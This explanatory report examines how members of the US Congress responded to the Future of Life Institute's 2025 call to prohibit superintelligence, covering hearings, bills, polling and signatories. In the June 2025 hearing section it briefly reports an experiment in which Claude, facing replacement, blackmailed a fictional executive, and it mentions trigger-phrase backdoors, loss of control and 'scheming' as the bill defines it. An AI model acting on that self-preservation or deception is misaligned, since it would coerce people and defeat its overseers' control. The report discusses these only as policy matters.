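# How the US Congress received the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

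## What the statement asked for

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit, published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform every human at nearly every kind of mental work. Its signatories came from both ends of American politics and included Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Only governments can impose a prohibition, and many of the leading AI companies are American, so the US Congress is an obvious place to look for a response. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Whether the statement changed any legislator's position depends partly on what it asked legislators to do, and the people who wrote and signed it did not all agree on that.

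FLI was founded in 2014 and works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Its president is Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who does AI research. The statement was released on 22 October 2025, according to FLI's newsletter and news agency reports from that day. Readers may find wrong dates, because FLI's online copy of the press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, is dated 27 March 2026, and an FLI list dates the statement 22 September 2025.

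The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", with no end date, to be lifted only when there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably". A paragraph of context above the call defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that beat every mathematician and programmer alive, but planned and persuaded no better than an average person, would not meet that definition. It might well meet the lower threshold in the press release, "most cognitive tasks".

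### Two earlier statements

FLI's open letter of March 2023 had been more specific. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) recalled that Silicon Valley did not heed it. Still, a legislator could see what FLI was asking for, because the letter set GPT-4 as the limit and six months as the minimum pause.

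Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a separate non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, which by contrast requested no law or other measure. Its only sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did Ted Lieu, a sitting member of the House.

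The 2025 statement falls between the two. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it, wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that it was more prescriptive than a declaration of priorities but did not call for a pause in AI development today. Other signatories read the same sentence differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". A proposal in Congress for compulsory safety testing would have matched Russell's reading but fallen well short of the other signatory's.

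### Signatures and polling

The number of signatories grew fast and then levelled off. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 on the day of release. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs*, put the number above 1,000 that morning, while TechCentral.ie's *Experts call for a halt to the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) still reported 850 a day later. FLI announced more than 15,000 by the evening of 22 October. The low early figures probably reflect the names FLI had gathered beforehand, and the jump probably reflects members of the public signing online.

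Mowshowitz saw 32,214 signatures when he wrote his post, and the Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 in its newsletter. FLI's October newsletter was titled *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, but its body text put the number at "almost 65,000". In late July 2026 the counter showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. About nine in ten of those signatures were already there by the October newsletter.

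FLI also released a national poll with the statement. According to the polling firm's full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 2,000 US adults answered between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read a description of "Superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. The description also said that proponents expect enormous benefits, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think the step up from expert-level AI could take months or even weeks. When asked how such AI should be developed, 64% said either never or only after confirmation of control and safety. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, whose publisher receives donations from FLI, puts these groups at 30%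 and 34% respectively. Just 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible". On advanced AI in general, 73% backed "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12% opposed strong regulation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

Tegmark said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence," and he repeated the figure in a later debate. He got it by subtracting the 5% who chose the fastest option from 100%, which works only if everyone else counts as opposed to a race. Bryson Gillette sorted the answers into 64% "not bought in", 16% ambiguous and 16% "bought in". The last group includes the 5% and about 11% who were content to let normal business processes decide, and who did not ask for a race or for anyone to stop one. Roughly 4% fit none of the groups and were presumably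 unsure.

Even the 5% depends on how the question is asked. When the pollsters had people rate several approaches to AI development separately, 39% of those who knew least about current AI supported unrestricted development. That group is 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone make up nearly 6% of everyone surveyed. The 64% is safer for a politician to quote, but the pollsters summarise the cautious option as confirming that AI "can be controlled and made safe", and the stricter phrase "scientific agreement" comes from FLI's account of the result.

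### What a bill would have to settle

The statement's definition of superintelligence would have been hard to write into a bill. Courts and companies would need to know which cognitive tasks count, which humans set the standard, and how large a margin is "significant". Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and others had just published a scoring system for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* reports that GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 an estimated 57%. But the top of that scale is the level of a well-educated adult, and superintelligence begins somewhere above it.

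The statement would prohibit *development*, so a law based on it would have to apply before there is a finished system to test. In 2023 FLI proposed using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in for how powerful the resulting system would be. The 2025 statement includes no such measure. Mowshowitz took it to mean that nobody should be allowed to do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He argued that such a law would hardly affect AI development for the next few years, since the statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence that soon. A regulator would still need an agreed way to estimate that chance, which experts dispute.

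The statement doesn't say who would certify that a scientific consensus exists. Congress could give the job to a federal agency, the National Academies or an international panel. The choice matters a great deal because the certifier would decide whether one of the two conditions for lifting the ban had been met. Respondents to FLI's poll ranked international scientific organisations first as the people to decide on advanced AI, with national regulators very close behind. The wording is also demanding, because scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which is partly a forecast of how particular companies will behave.

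Public buy-in is even harder to define in a bill. The United States has no national referendum. If a vote in Congress counts as the public's consent, the condition adds little, since Congress can already repeal its own laws. If a poll counts, the bill must specify the question and the level of support required, and FLI's own survey shows how much answers change with the wording. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post doubted that any technology, from fire to the cellphone, had ever met the two conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to hold back AI more or less forever.

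Finally, the sentence does not specify an enforcing agency, a penalty or a jurisdiction. A US statute would bind American laboratories first, and foreign ones only as far as the US government could enforce it against them. The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, who had signed the statement, conceded in *Superintelligence*, an episode about it, that a ban by one country alone carries competitive risks that "aren't easily hand-waved away".

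### Dean Ball's objection and the replies

The statement's best-known critic, Dean Ball, argued that these gaps were a substantive problem. Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, had been an adviser in the Trump White House and had helped write its AI Action Plan. On X, he called the statement counterproductive and silly. Marketing AI Institute quotes part of his reasoning. He argued that nobody can show superintelligence is safe without building it, or at least large parts of it, so a ban that ends on proof of safety needs some "sanctioned venue and institution" where it can be built. In practice, he said, that would be a consortium of governments, which already have armies and police, with sole control of the most powerful technology ever made. Ball thought this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". Without such a global body, however, he expected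 someone to build it soon after it became technically possible.

Sriram Krishnan endorsed the argument and dismissed the statement as a "Stop AI" letter. His opinion mattered because he was then a top White House adviser on AI policy. Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reports that he said he would leave the post at the end of June 2026. His "Stop AI" label describes the text poorly, because the context paragraph opens with the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring, and the prohibition covers only superintelligence. Mowshowitz also pointed out that Krishnan did not expect even AGI any time soon, which makes it odd to treat a ban on something beyond AGI as a ban on AI.

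The blogger Scott Alexander answered Ball by defending vague statements in general. He argued that people first establish that many of them care about a goal, and work out detailed plans afterwards. He also questioned Ball's guess about the form a ban would take, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing. Ball accepted a comparison with the abolition of slavery, up to a point. He replied that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever", but the "until proven safe" part worried him because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had imagined that the drafters put the condition in as a concession to people like Ball.

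Tegmark replied on X that campaigners were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to put into practice, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about what intelligence is. The analogy works well enough as a defence of the signatories, but it is less help to someone drafting a law, who has to define the terms.

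The two men later continued the argument in a podcast debate, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball said that any statutory definition would cover systems people want. He described an AI that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and was better than any human at law and coding, and guessed that one would exist by about 2030 without the dangers Tegmark feared. Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. It could list the outcomes society will not accept, such as help for terrorists with bioweapons or the overthrow of the US government, and require companies to prove to independent experts that their systems will not cause them, much as drug makers must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before they sell a medicine.

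Ball pointed out that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban. So on Tegmark's account, a member of Congress could do what FLI wanted without voting to prohibit superintelligence by name. Ball did not like licensing much better. He argued that AI is so general that a regulator with power over all of it would soon face demands to block any model that eliminates jobs, and that established industries would use the regulator to protect themselves. He preferred to let standards develop from experience and lawsuits, though he granted that lawsuits do little about the most extreme risks. Tegmark thought that approach had worked for cars but would fail for any technology where even one mistake would be unacceptable. He also complained that many people he had spoken to on Capitol Hill saw only a choice between going forward with AI and stopping it. He wanted to build controllable tools quickly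 and leave superintelligence until someone knew how to control it.

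## What members of Congress had said about superintelligence before the statement

Several members of Congress had talked publicly about superintelligence before 22 October 2025, and two senators had defined it in a bill. These earlier positions help show whether members changed their views after the statement. For example, a member who called for safety testing in June and again in November had not changed position. Some members sounded as alarmed as the people who later signed the statement, but they wanted testing, federal rules or a faster race with China rather than a prohibition.

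### The June 2025 hearing

The fullest discussion took place on 25 June 2025, at a hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Most of the hearing, which ran about 100 minutes, dealt with how to stay ahead of China (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, warned the members against slowing down out of fear. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said America could win the race but also had to get safety right, and he expected very powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027. The third witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had earlier helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, was the one who brought up superintelligence.

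Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. The first was the competition for commercial, military and political advantage, with AI as a new tool. The second was a race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems. He wanted the United States to win the first race by deregulating, building faster and keeping its best technology out of Chinese hands. On superintelligence, he asked Congress for a classified programme to test AI systems for risks of weaponisation and loss of control. He also suggested a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

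Beall went further in his written testimony, which the House published. He wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the two countries may need a treaty. He left out both points when he spoke, and he said "a crisis" where the written text has "an existential crisis". Neither version asks Congress to ban anything.

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, came closest to the statement's reasoning. He played a clip from *The Matrix* and described AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He said of AI in general, whether American or Chinese, that "it should not be released until we know it is safe". He was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and comply with the laws that apply to humans, but he didn't explain how anyone would check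 either requirement.

Krishnamoorthi's condition resembles the statement's demand for proof of safety, but it applies to release, while the statement would stop development. Under a rule like his, a company could build AGI and keep it in its own data centres indefinitely. That makes the rule much weaker, but it also avoids Dean Ball's objection that nobody can prove a system safe without building it. Krishnamoorthi did not mention public consent, the statement's other condition.

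Only two members used the word superintelligence or its abbreviation, ASI, and they drew nearly opposite conclusions about it. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, said Beall's testimony made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to contend with. She ran out of time and requested written answers, and she proposed no measure of her own. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat from New York, said the first country to reach ASI would probably be the superpower of the century. He wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project", and spent most of his remaining time on electricity.

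Other Democrats raised narrower proposals. Ro Khanna asked whether outside checks should be mandatory for some high-risk uses of AI, and Clark said it was too early because nobody had agreed on the tests yet. Seth Moulton wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI by America's adversaries.

The Republicans talked mostly about chips, energy and Chinese theft of American technology, but three of them also pressed the witnesses on the dangers. Neal Dunn of Florida asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude, facing replacement, tried to blackmail an executive at a fictional company. Clark told him not to worry, because AI companies do this research and publish it. Clark then explained that developers can give a model hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase, and Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better.

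Dusty Johnson of South Dakota suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". The newsletter Transformer quoted that line as a sign of growing concern about AI. But Johnson went on to ask whether too much attention to safety would slow America down, and he wanted urgency so that America would win.

Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked the most specific question about losing control. He understood that AI would soon be able to do its own research and development, and might then solve problems in ways people couldn't always control. He asked what red line the United States could not let China cross. Beall put it at an AGI-level system that can build its own successors, and Moran said he "absolutely" agreed. It is hard to tell whether he would have held an American company to the same limit, because his question was about China and he had said earlier that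 America could win if government got out of the way of its innovators. Moran also published an article on the subject on 7 October 2025, two weeks before the statement.

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, written that week, said the members had shown an awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier, and mentioned a recent article by Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. The Transformer article acknowledged that the idea of Washington waking up might be wishful thinking, since it had seemed to do so once before, in the spring of 2023.

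### The 99–1 vote on state AI laws

Transformer had a more immediate reason for caution, because Congress seemed ready to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, had put a moratorium on state AI laws into his party's budget bill. Such a moratorium is a form of preemption, in which a federal measure blocks or overrides state laws. It had also come up at the June hearing, where Moulton worried that Congress would lose the chance to learn from what the states tried.

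On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, sponsored the amendment. Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

Senators and their allies argued against the moratorium by citing harms that AI and social media were already causing. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles. Blackburn told MeriTalk that the provision could let Big Tech go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". PBS reported that parents whose children had died after online harms also appealed to lawmakers. One, a mother from Florida, said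 the moratorium would give AI companies a licence to sell dangerous products with no accountability. The Markup (2025) reported that Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, greeted the result with "This is how you take on big tech!"

Axios (2025) also reported that some Republicans thought their own states had valuable AI rules, and that some disliked the moratorium's risk to popular internet grants. Cantwell said that states enforcing AI laws could lose their share of $42 billion in broadband funding, while Cruz said the measure applied only to a new $500 million fund. Cantwell counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general who opposed the moratorium.

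Distrust of the industry united Blackburn, a conservative, with Cantwell, a liberal, but neither was trying to stop AI development. Cantwell wanted a new federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership" while protecting consumers. Blackburn objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed its own rules on children's safety and privacy, which she expected to override state law. A state could enforce every law Cantwell listed without preventing any company from training a more powerful model.

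The lopsided vote also overstates how many senators felt strongly about the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove it after his compromise with Blackburn fell apart. Days earlier, Transformer had counted six Republican senators as critics and two more as unsure. Some of the 99 probably joined once the result was obvious. Inside Privacy noted that President Trump signed the budget on 4 July without the moratorium, though the moratorium's supporters later tried again by other means.

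### What Bernie Sanders had said

Sanders, the Vermont independent, was one of the 99. Later that month he talked about AI at length in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI ‘Doomsday Scenario’ That Worries Top Experts*. Despite the headline, most of the interview is about work. Sanders said the most important issue was whether workers or "the people on top" would benefit from the technology. He wanted workers to share in higher productivity, for example through a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. He also discussed loneliness and mental health, and worried about people who spend their days with chatbots instead of friends.

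In the interview, three months before the statement, loss of control came up only when the interviewer asked whether Sanders had spoken to experts. He said that "very, very knowledgeable people" feared AI would come to dominate society, and that this was not science fiction. He attributed the fear to them and proposed nothing to address it. He also said that he had just been on the phone with one of the world's leading AI experts, whom he wouldn't name, and that this expert shared the concern.

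The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced it in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a regulator has set safety rules. This goes far beyond his earlier call for a shorter working week. His position clearly changed, but the reason is uncertain.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, had gone furthest in legislation. They introduced their bill on 29 September 2025, 23 days before FLI published the statement. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all of these characteristics:

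- It can work effectively on its own for long periods, pursuing broad goals in open-ended settings.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control, which poses "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The bill requires much less cognitive ability than the statement, which refers to "all humans" and "essentially all" tasks. But the bill also requires autonomy and a capacity for self-modification, which the statement doesn't mention. A system that outperformed every human at everything but couldn't modify itself would be superintelligent under the statement but not under the bill. The bill also doesn't specify which humans set the standard, a drafting problem it shares with the statement.

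That matters less because the definition doesn't decide who has to obey the bill. The obligations apply to anyone developing an "advanced" AI system, which means one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The statement has no measurable threshold of this kind. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different threshold, but Congress would have to approve it in a joint resolution.

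Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Energy Department would have to set up a programme to test these systems. The testers would look for weaponisation by adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control and "scheming", which the bill defines as behaviour meant to deceive a system's designers or operators. They would try to break each system's safeguards as skilled attackers would, and give the developer a formal report. Beall had asked the House committee for a similar programme three months earlier. Some of the categories are very wide. Loss of control, for example, includes any behaviour contrary to instructions, which would cover a chatbot answering in French after being told to use English.

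Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). The duty would begin when a company took steps to start a training run. A company that refused could not legally deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation.

Press reports made the bill sound stricter than it was. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model could not reach consumers until it met the bill's safety criteria, and Reason (2025) wrote of "testing and approval" by the Energy Department. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that took part and supplied what the department requested could release a model that had done badly in every test. The bill also defines deployment as giving access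 to people outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover a company's use of its own system. MacKenzie's summary for an advocacy group, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, described the bill more accurately, as requiring testing before deployment. The blog Chemical Facility Security News noted in its *Review* (2025) that the bill provided no new money and no formal power to regulate, but predicted that compulsory disclosure and heavy fines would together turn into active regulation.

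Under the bill, the department's programme would have to help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. If that seemed likely, it would also draw up options for "preventing or managing" its development, including nationalisation. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, covering matters such as licensing and monitoring AI hardware, and would then update the plan every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

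A Republican and a Democrat had already asked a federal department to work out how the government might prevent superintelligence, though they left a later Congress to decide whether to do so. They didn't emphasise this in public. In the press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), neither senator mentions superintelligence in his quoted remarks. Hawley talked about national security, civil liberties and labour protections, and Blumenthal about unsafe products that companies had rushed to market.

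The bill went to the Commerce Committee, an unpromising place for it. Cruz still chaired the committee, and that same month he had introduced the first bill in his own plan to strengthen American leadership in AI, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group. In June 2026, Legisletter's bill tracker *S. 2938* still listed the September referral as the latest action.

### Three tests for a changed position

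With these earlier positions in hand, a later one is good evidence of the statement's influence if it passes three tests:

1. The member asks for something new, compared with his or her own record.
2. The member does so after 22 October 2025.
3. The member credits the statement or people who signed it.

Whether a member's response to the statement would be new depends on what that member had already said. Krishnamoorthi had called in June for proof of safety before release, but a call to limit development would be new. Hawley and Blumenthal had already raised the possibility of preventing superintelligence, so they would have to propose preventing it. For Sanders, almost any specific demand about superintelligence would be new. Torres would have to give up the idea that America should reach superintelligence first.

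When a member of Congress made a new demand after 22 October without crediting the statement, the timing alone does not show that the statement prompted it. On 28 October, for example, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, with cosponsors including Blumenthal and Murphy. Parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves attended the launch, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). Lawsuits over teenagers who killed themselves after forming close relationships with chatbots were already in the news, and Reason had discussed two of them at the start of the month. Five senators are also very unlikely to have agreed on a bill in six days, so the GUARD Act almost certainly had nothing to do with FLI's statement.

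The same problem affects bills that really are about superintelligence. A new AI model or a frightening incident could change a legislator's mind in the months after the statement. The same advances in AI could also have led to both the statement and the legislator's change of mind, since Congress could see them too.

Requiring credit helps with this, but it can miss some of the statement's influence. A senator's aide might read the statement and suggest a bill without anyone mentioning the statement in public, and some Democrats would not want to cite a document that Steve Bannon had signed. Requiring credit can also overstate the influence, because a politician can cite a popular statement to support something he already intended to do.

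Credit to a signatory is harder to interpret than credit to the statement itself. According to Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI*, Sanders later told CNN that the fear of AI running the world was less outrageous than people had thought. He cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and signatory who expects AI to be smarter than humans soon, and with whom he had held an event at Georgetown University. Read literally, this passes the third test, but Hinton had been giving the same warning since 2023, and Sanders could have heard it from him even if FLI had never published anything.

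## Who signed, and which members of Congress they could reach

Congress had been hearing from AI scientists like Hinton for years. FLI also collected signatures from people legislators would know from politics: two conservative broadcasters, several former security officials, evangelical leaders and seven former members of Congress. Almost certainly no sitting member signed, so the signatories could affect what Congress did only by persuading or pressuring members.

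In CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*, Tegmark said he had written to the heads of all the major US AI developers but hadn't expected them to sign, because he thought competition left them unable to stop. He wanted instead to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government "just steps in". He said earlier arguments about AI had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds", but the criticism had now gone mainstream.

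### Whether a sitting member signed

Don Beyer, a Democratic representative from Virginia, commented on the statement but probably did not sign it. Mowshowitz introduced a set of quotations, including Beyer's, as comments by "signers". But Beyer wrote of a danger "raised by these leading thinkers", which would be an odd way to describe a group he had joined.

Publicity from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is better evidence. Mowshowitz listed the ten names at the top of the statement's front page, and the tenth was Joe Crowley, who had left the House almost seven years earlier. FLI is unlikely to have placed him above a serving representative. Its October newsletter also advertised seven former members of Congress and no current ones. CBS News reported that several British and European parliamentarians had signed but mentioned no American counterpart.

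Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (September 2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. This is consistent with no well-known member of Congress having signed the statement, although a reporter might not count signing as a call for an outright ban, because the statement's prohibition is conditional.

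The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, most of them from the public, so a member of Congress could have signed online and told nobody. Such a signature would matter little here, since a stated position has to be on the record.

Sitting members of Congress can sign statements of this kind. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and the Center for AI Safety's page for it lists him as "Congressman, US House of Representatives".

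The 2023 sentence was much easier for a politician to sign, though. It asked for no particular measure, and the heads of leading AI companies had signed it too, so signing did not put Lieu at odds with the industry. The 2025 statement called for a prohibition, no head of a leading AI company had signed it, and a White House adviser publicly attacked it. A member could share all of the statement's concerns and still decline to sign for those reasons.

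### The former members of Congress

FLI counted seven former members, but its newsletter and press release don't name them. One of them, Crowley, appears on the front page. He is a New York Democrat who represented parts of Queens and the Bronx from 1999 to January 2019 and chaired the House Democratic Caucus for his last two years. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* reported former congressmen "from both sides of the aisle", so at least one of the other six must be a Republican.

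Jeff Denham, a California Republican who served in Congress from 2011 to 2019, may have signed the statement. He endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a later FLI-backed document that repeats the call for a prohibition, but many people who endorsed the declaration had not signed the statement.

Former members of Congress can get their phone calls returned, and they know which colleagues care about technology and what would worry them about a bill. Crowley is well placed in one respect, because Hakeem Jeffries, who succeeded him as caucus chair, was leading the House Democrats when the statement came out. But Crowley never served with members who first took office in January 2019 or later, including Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who beat him in the Democratic primary and took his seat.

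No public evidence shows that Crowley spoke to Jeffries or anyone else in Congress about superintelligence. Such private conversations rarely leave a record, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that none took place. Without the other six names, it is hard to know where else to look. The names also matter because a former chair of the Commerce Committee would have had far more influence over an AI bill than someone who served a single term decades ago.

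### Bannon, Beck and the populist right

Steve Bannon was Donald Trump's chief strategist in the White House and hosts the podcast *War Room*. Glenn Beck is a radio host who founded the conservative company Blaze Media. CBS News described their presence on the list as an attempt by FLI to appeal to Trump's Make America Great Again movement while his White House staff were trying to reduce limits on AI.

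The two broadcasters' support could give a Republican member political cover. Transformer noted that Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House science office, had recently dismissed the existential risk of AI. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" the week before. A Republican who called for limits on superintelligence would be contradicting both men, and a primary opponent might call that disloyal. The member could answer that Bannon agreed. The broadcasters could also press members by telling their audiences to call a particular member's office.

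Dastin wrote in the Reuters article *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* that support from figures such as Bannon reflected "potentially growing AI unease among the populist right". He added that people with Silicon Valley ties held influential roles in the administration. Neither Bannon nor Beck immediately answered his request for comment.

Dastin cautiously interprets Bannon's signature as a symptom of the unease rather than its cause. Republican members could have picked up the same unease from their voters or from each other. Blackburn and most of her Republican colleagues had voted against the moratorium on state AI laws almost four months before Bannon signed.

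FLI's newsletter also cited a poll in which 70% of Republicans said that oversight of AI companies was extremely or very important, about the same share as among voters generally. If the poll is right, a Republican in Congress who wanted more oversight didn't need much political protection from Bannon. His support might matter more for a prohibition on superintelligence, which is a more radical demand.

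The statement reached conservative readers through the youth organisation Turning Point USA, which reported it without criticism and included results from FLI's poll. That coverage doesn't show whether those readers then contacted Congress. The campaign group ControlAI says it has helped people send their elected officials over 195,000 messages in favour of prohibiting superintelligence. This self-reported figure is a measure of pressure, though it doesn't show whether any official was persuaded. No similar figure exists for listeners who acted because Bannon or Beck had signed. Bannon's later campaigning on AI is a better test of his influence than his signature.

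### The former security officials

Admiral Mike Mullen chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest military post, under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Susan Rice was Obama's national security adviser and later ran domestic policy for Joe Biden. Their signatures are relevant to what is probably the most common objection in Congress, that China will get superintelligence first if America holds back, because it is difficult to call a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs naive about foreign threats.

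But Mullen and Rice gave members very little they could use. Hardin's press release quotes Prince Harry twice but contains no comment from either of them. A senator who wanted to know how a US prohibition would restrain Chinese laboratories could not have learned from it whether Mullen had an answer.

The press release describes Jon Wolfsthal as a special assistant to the president and a senior director at the National Security Council, but omits that he held those jobs under Obama. In his comment on AGI, a lower threshold than superintelligence, he said that a technology that might escape human control "must not be unleashed" until its developers know that it cannot escape. His condition is close to the one Krishnamoorthi had proposed in June for releasing AI systems.

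Mark Beall had the most direct access to Congress, as he had testified at a hearing in June. Tokuda cited his testimony there when she voiced alarm about superintelligence. This is the closest any of these officials came to a documented effect on what a member said, and it happened four months before the statement.

Congress learned nothing new about his views from his signature, either. The Center for AI Safety already listed him as a signatory of its 2023 statement on AI risk, identifying him as a former director of AI strategy and policy at the Defense Department.

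Beall still had access to lawmakers in 2026, when he spoke at one of their gatherings about AI. According to a news report on Rep. Min's website, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether people were engineering their own destruction. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, was more enthusiastic. He compared one company's technology to *Star Trek* and asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms.

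Many of the members there were worried by AI companies' disclosures, particularly Anthropic's claim that its Mythos model could get past traditional cybersecurity. Beall was also there, but Anthropic's announcement is a more obvious explanation for their concern than the statement he had signed the previous autumn.

### The evangelical leaders

Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who was among Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, signed the statement. Transformer called him one of the most notable signatories and took his signature as further evidence of strong concern about AI on the religious right. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, also signed.

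Evangelical voters matter a great deal to Republican members, and churches have organised them on other issues for decades. Moore could also make a different argument from the scientists. In the press release he called creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Someone who believes building such a machine is wrong in itself can oppose it without deciding whether Hinton or his critics are right about the odds of disaster.

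Kim was milder, warning against racing to build superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters" and against machines that people cannot control. A member of Congress could fully agree with him and still vote only for safety standards.

Churchgoers may have written to Congress because of Moore or Kim, but there is no known count of such letters and no member is known to have mentioned any. Moore's closest political tie was to Trump rather than to a legislator, and the White House was hostile to this kind of warning when he signed. His example could plausibly have made it easier for a religious conservative in Congress to speak up, but this is so far unconfirmed.

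### The case for and against a mixed list

The signatories' variety was deliberate, and FLI was proud of it. FLI asked in its newsletter who would have predicted that Bannon and Rice would sign the same letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group to have backed any letter on AI safety.

The list includes signatories from the left and the right, which makes it harder for either party to treat superintelligence as the other side's cause. A Republican can cite Bannon or Moore, and a Democrat can cite Rice or Crowley. This mostly helps members who are already concerned, because it makes it easier for them to say so. It does less to persuade unconcerned members, because celebrities and politicians from both parties can all be wrong about a technical question.

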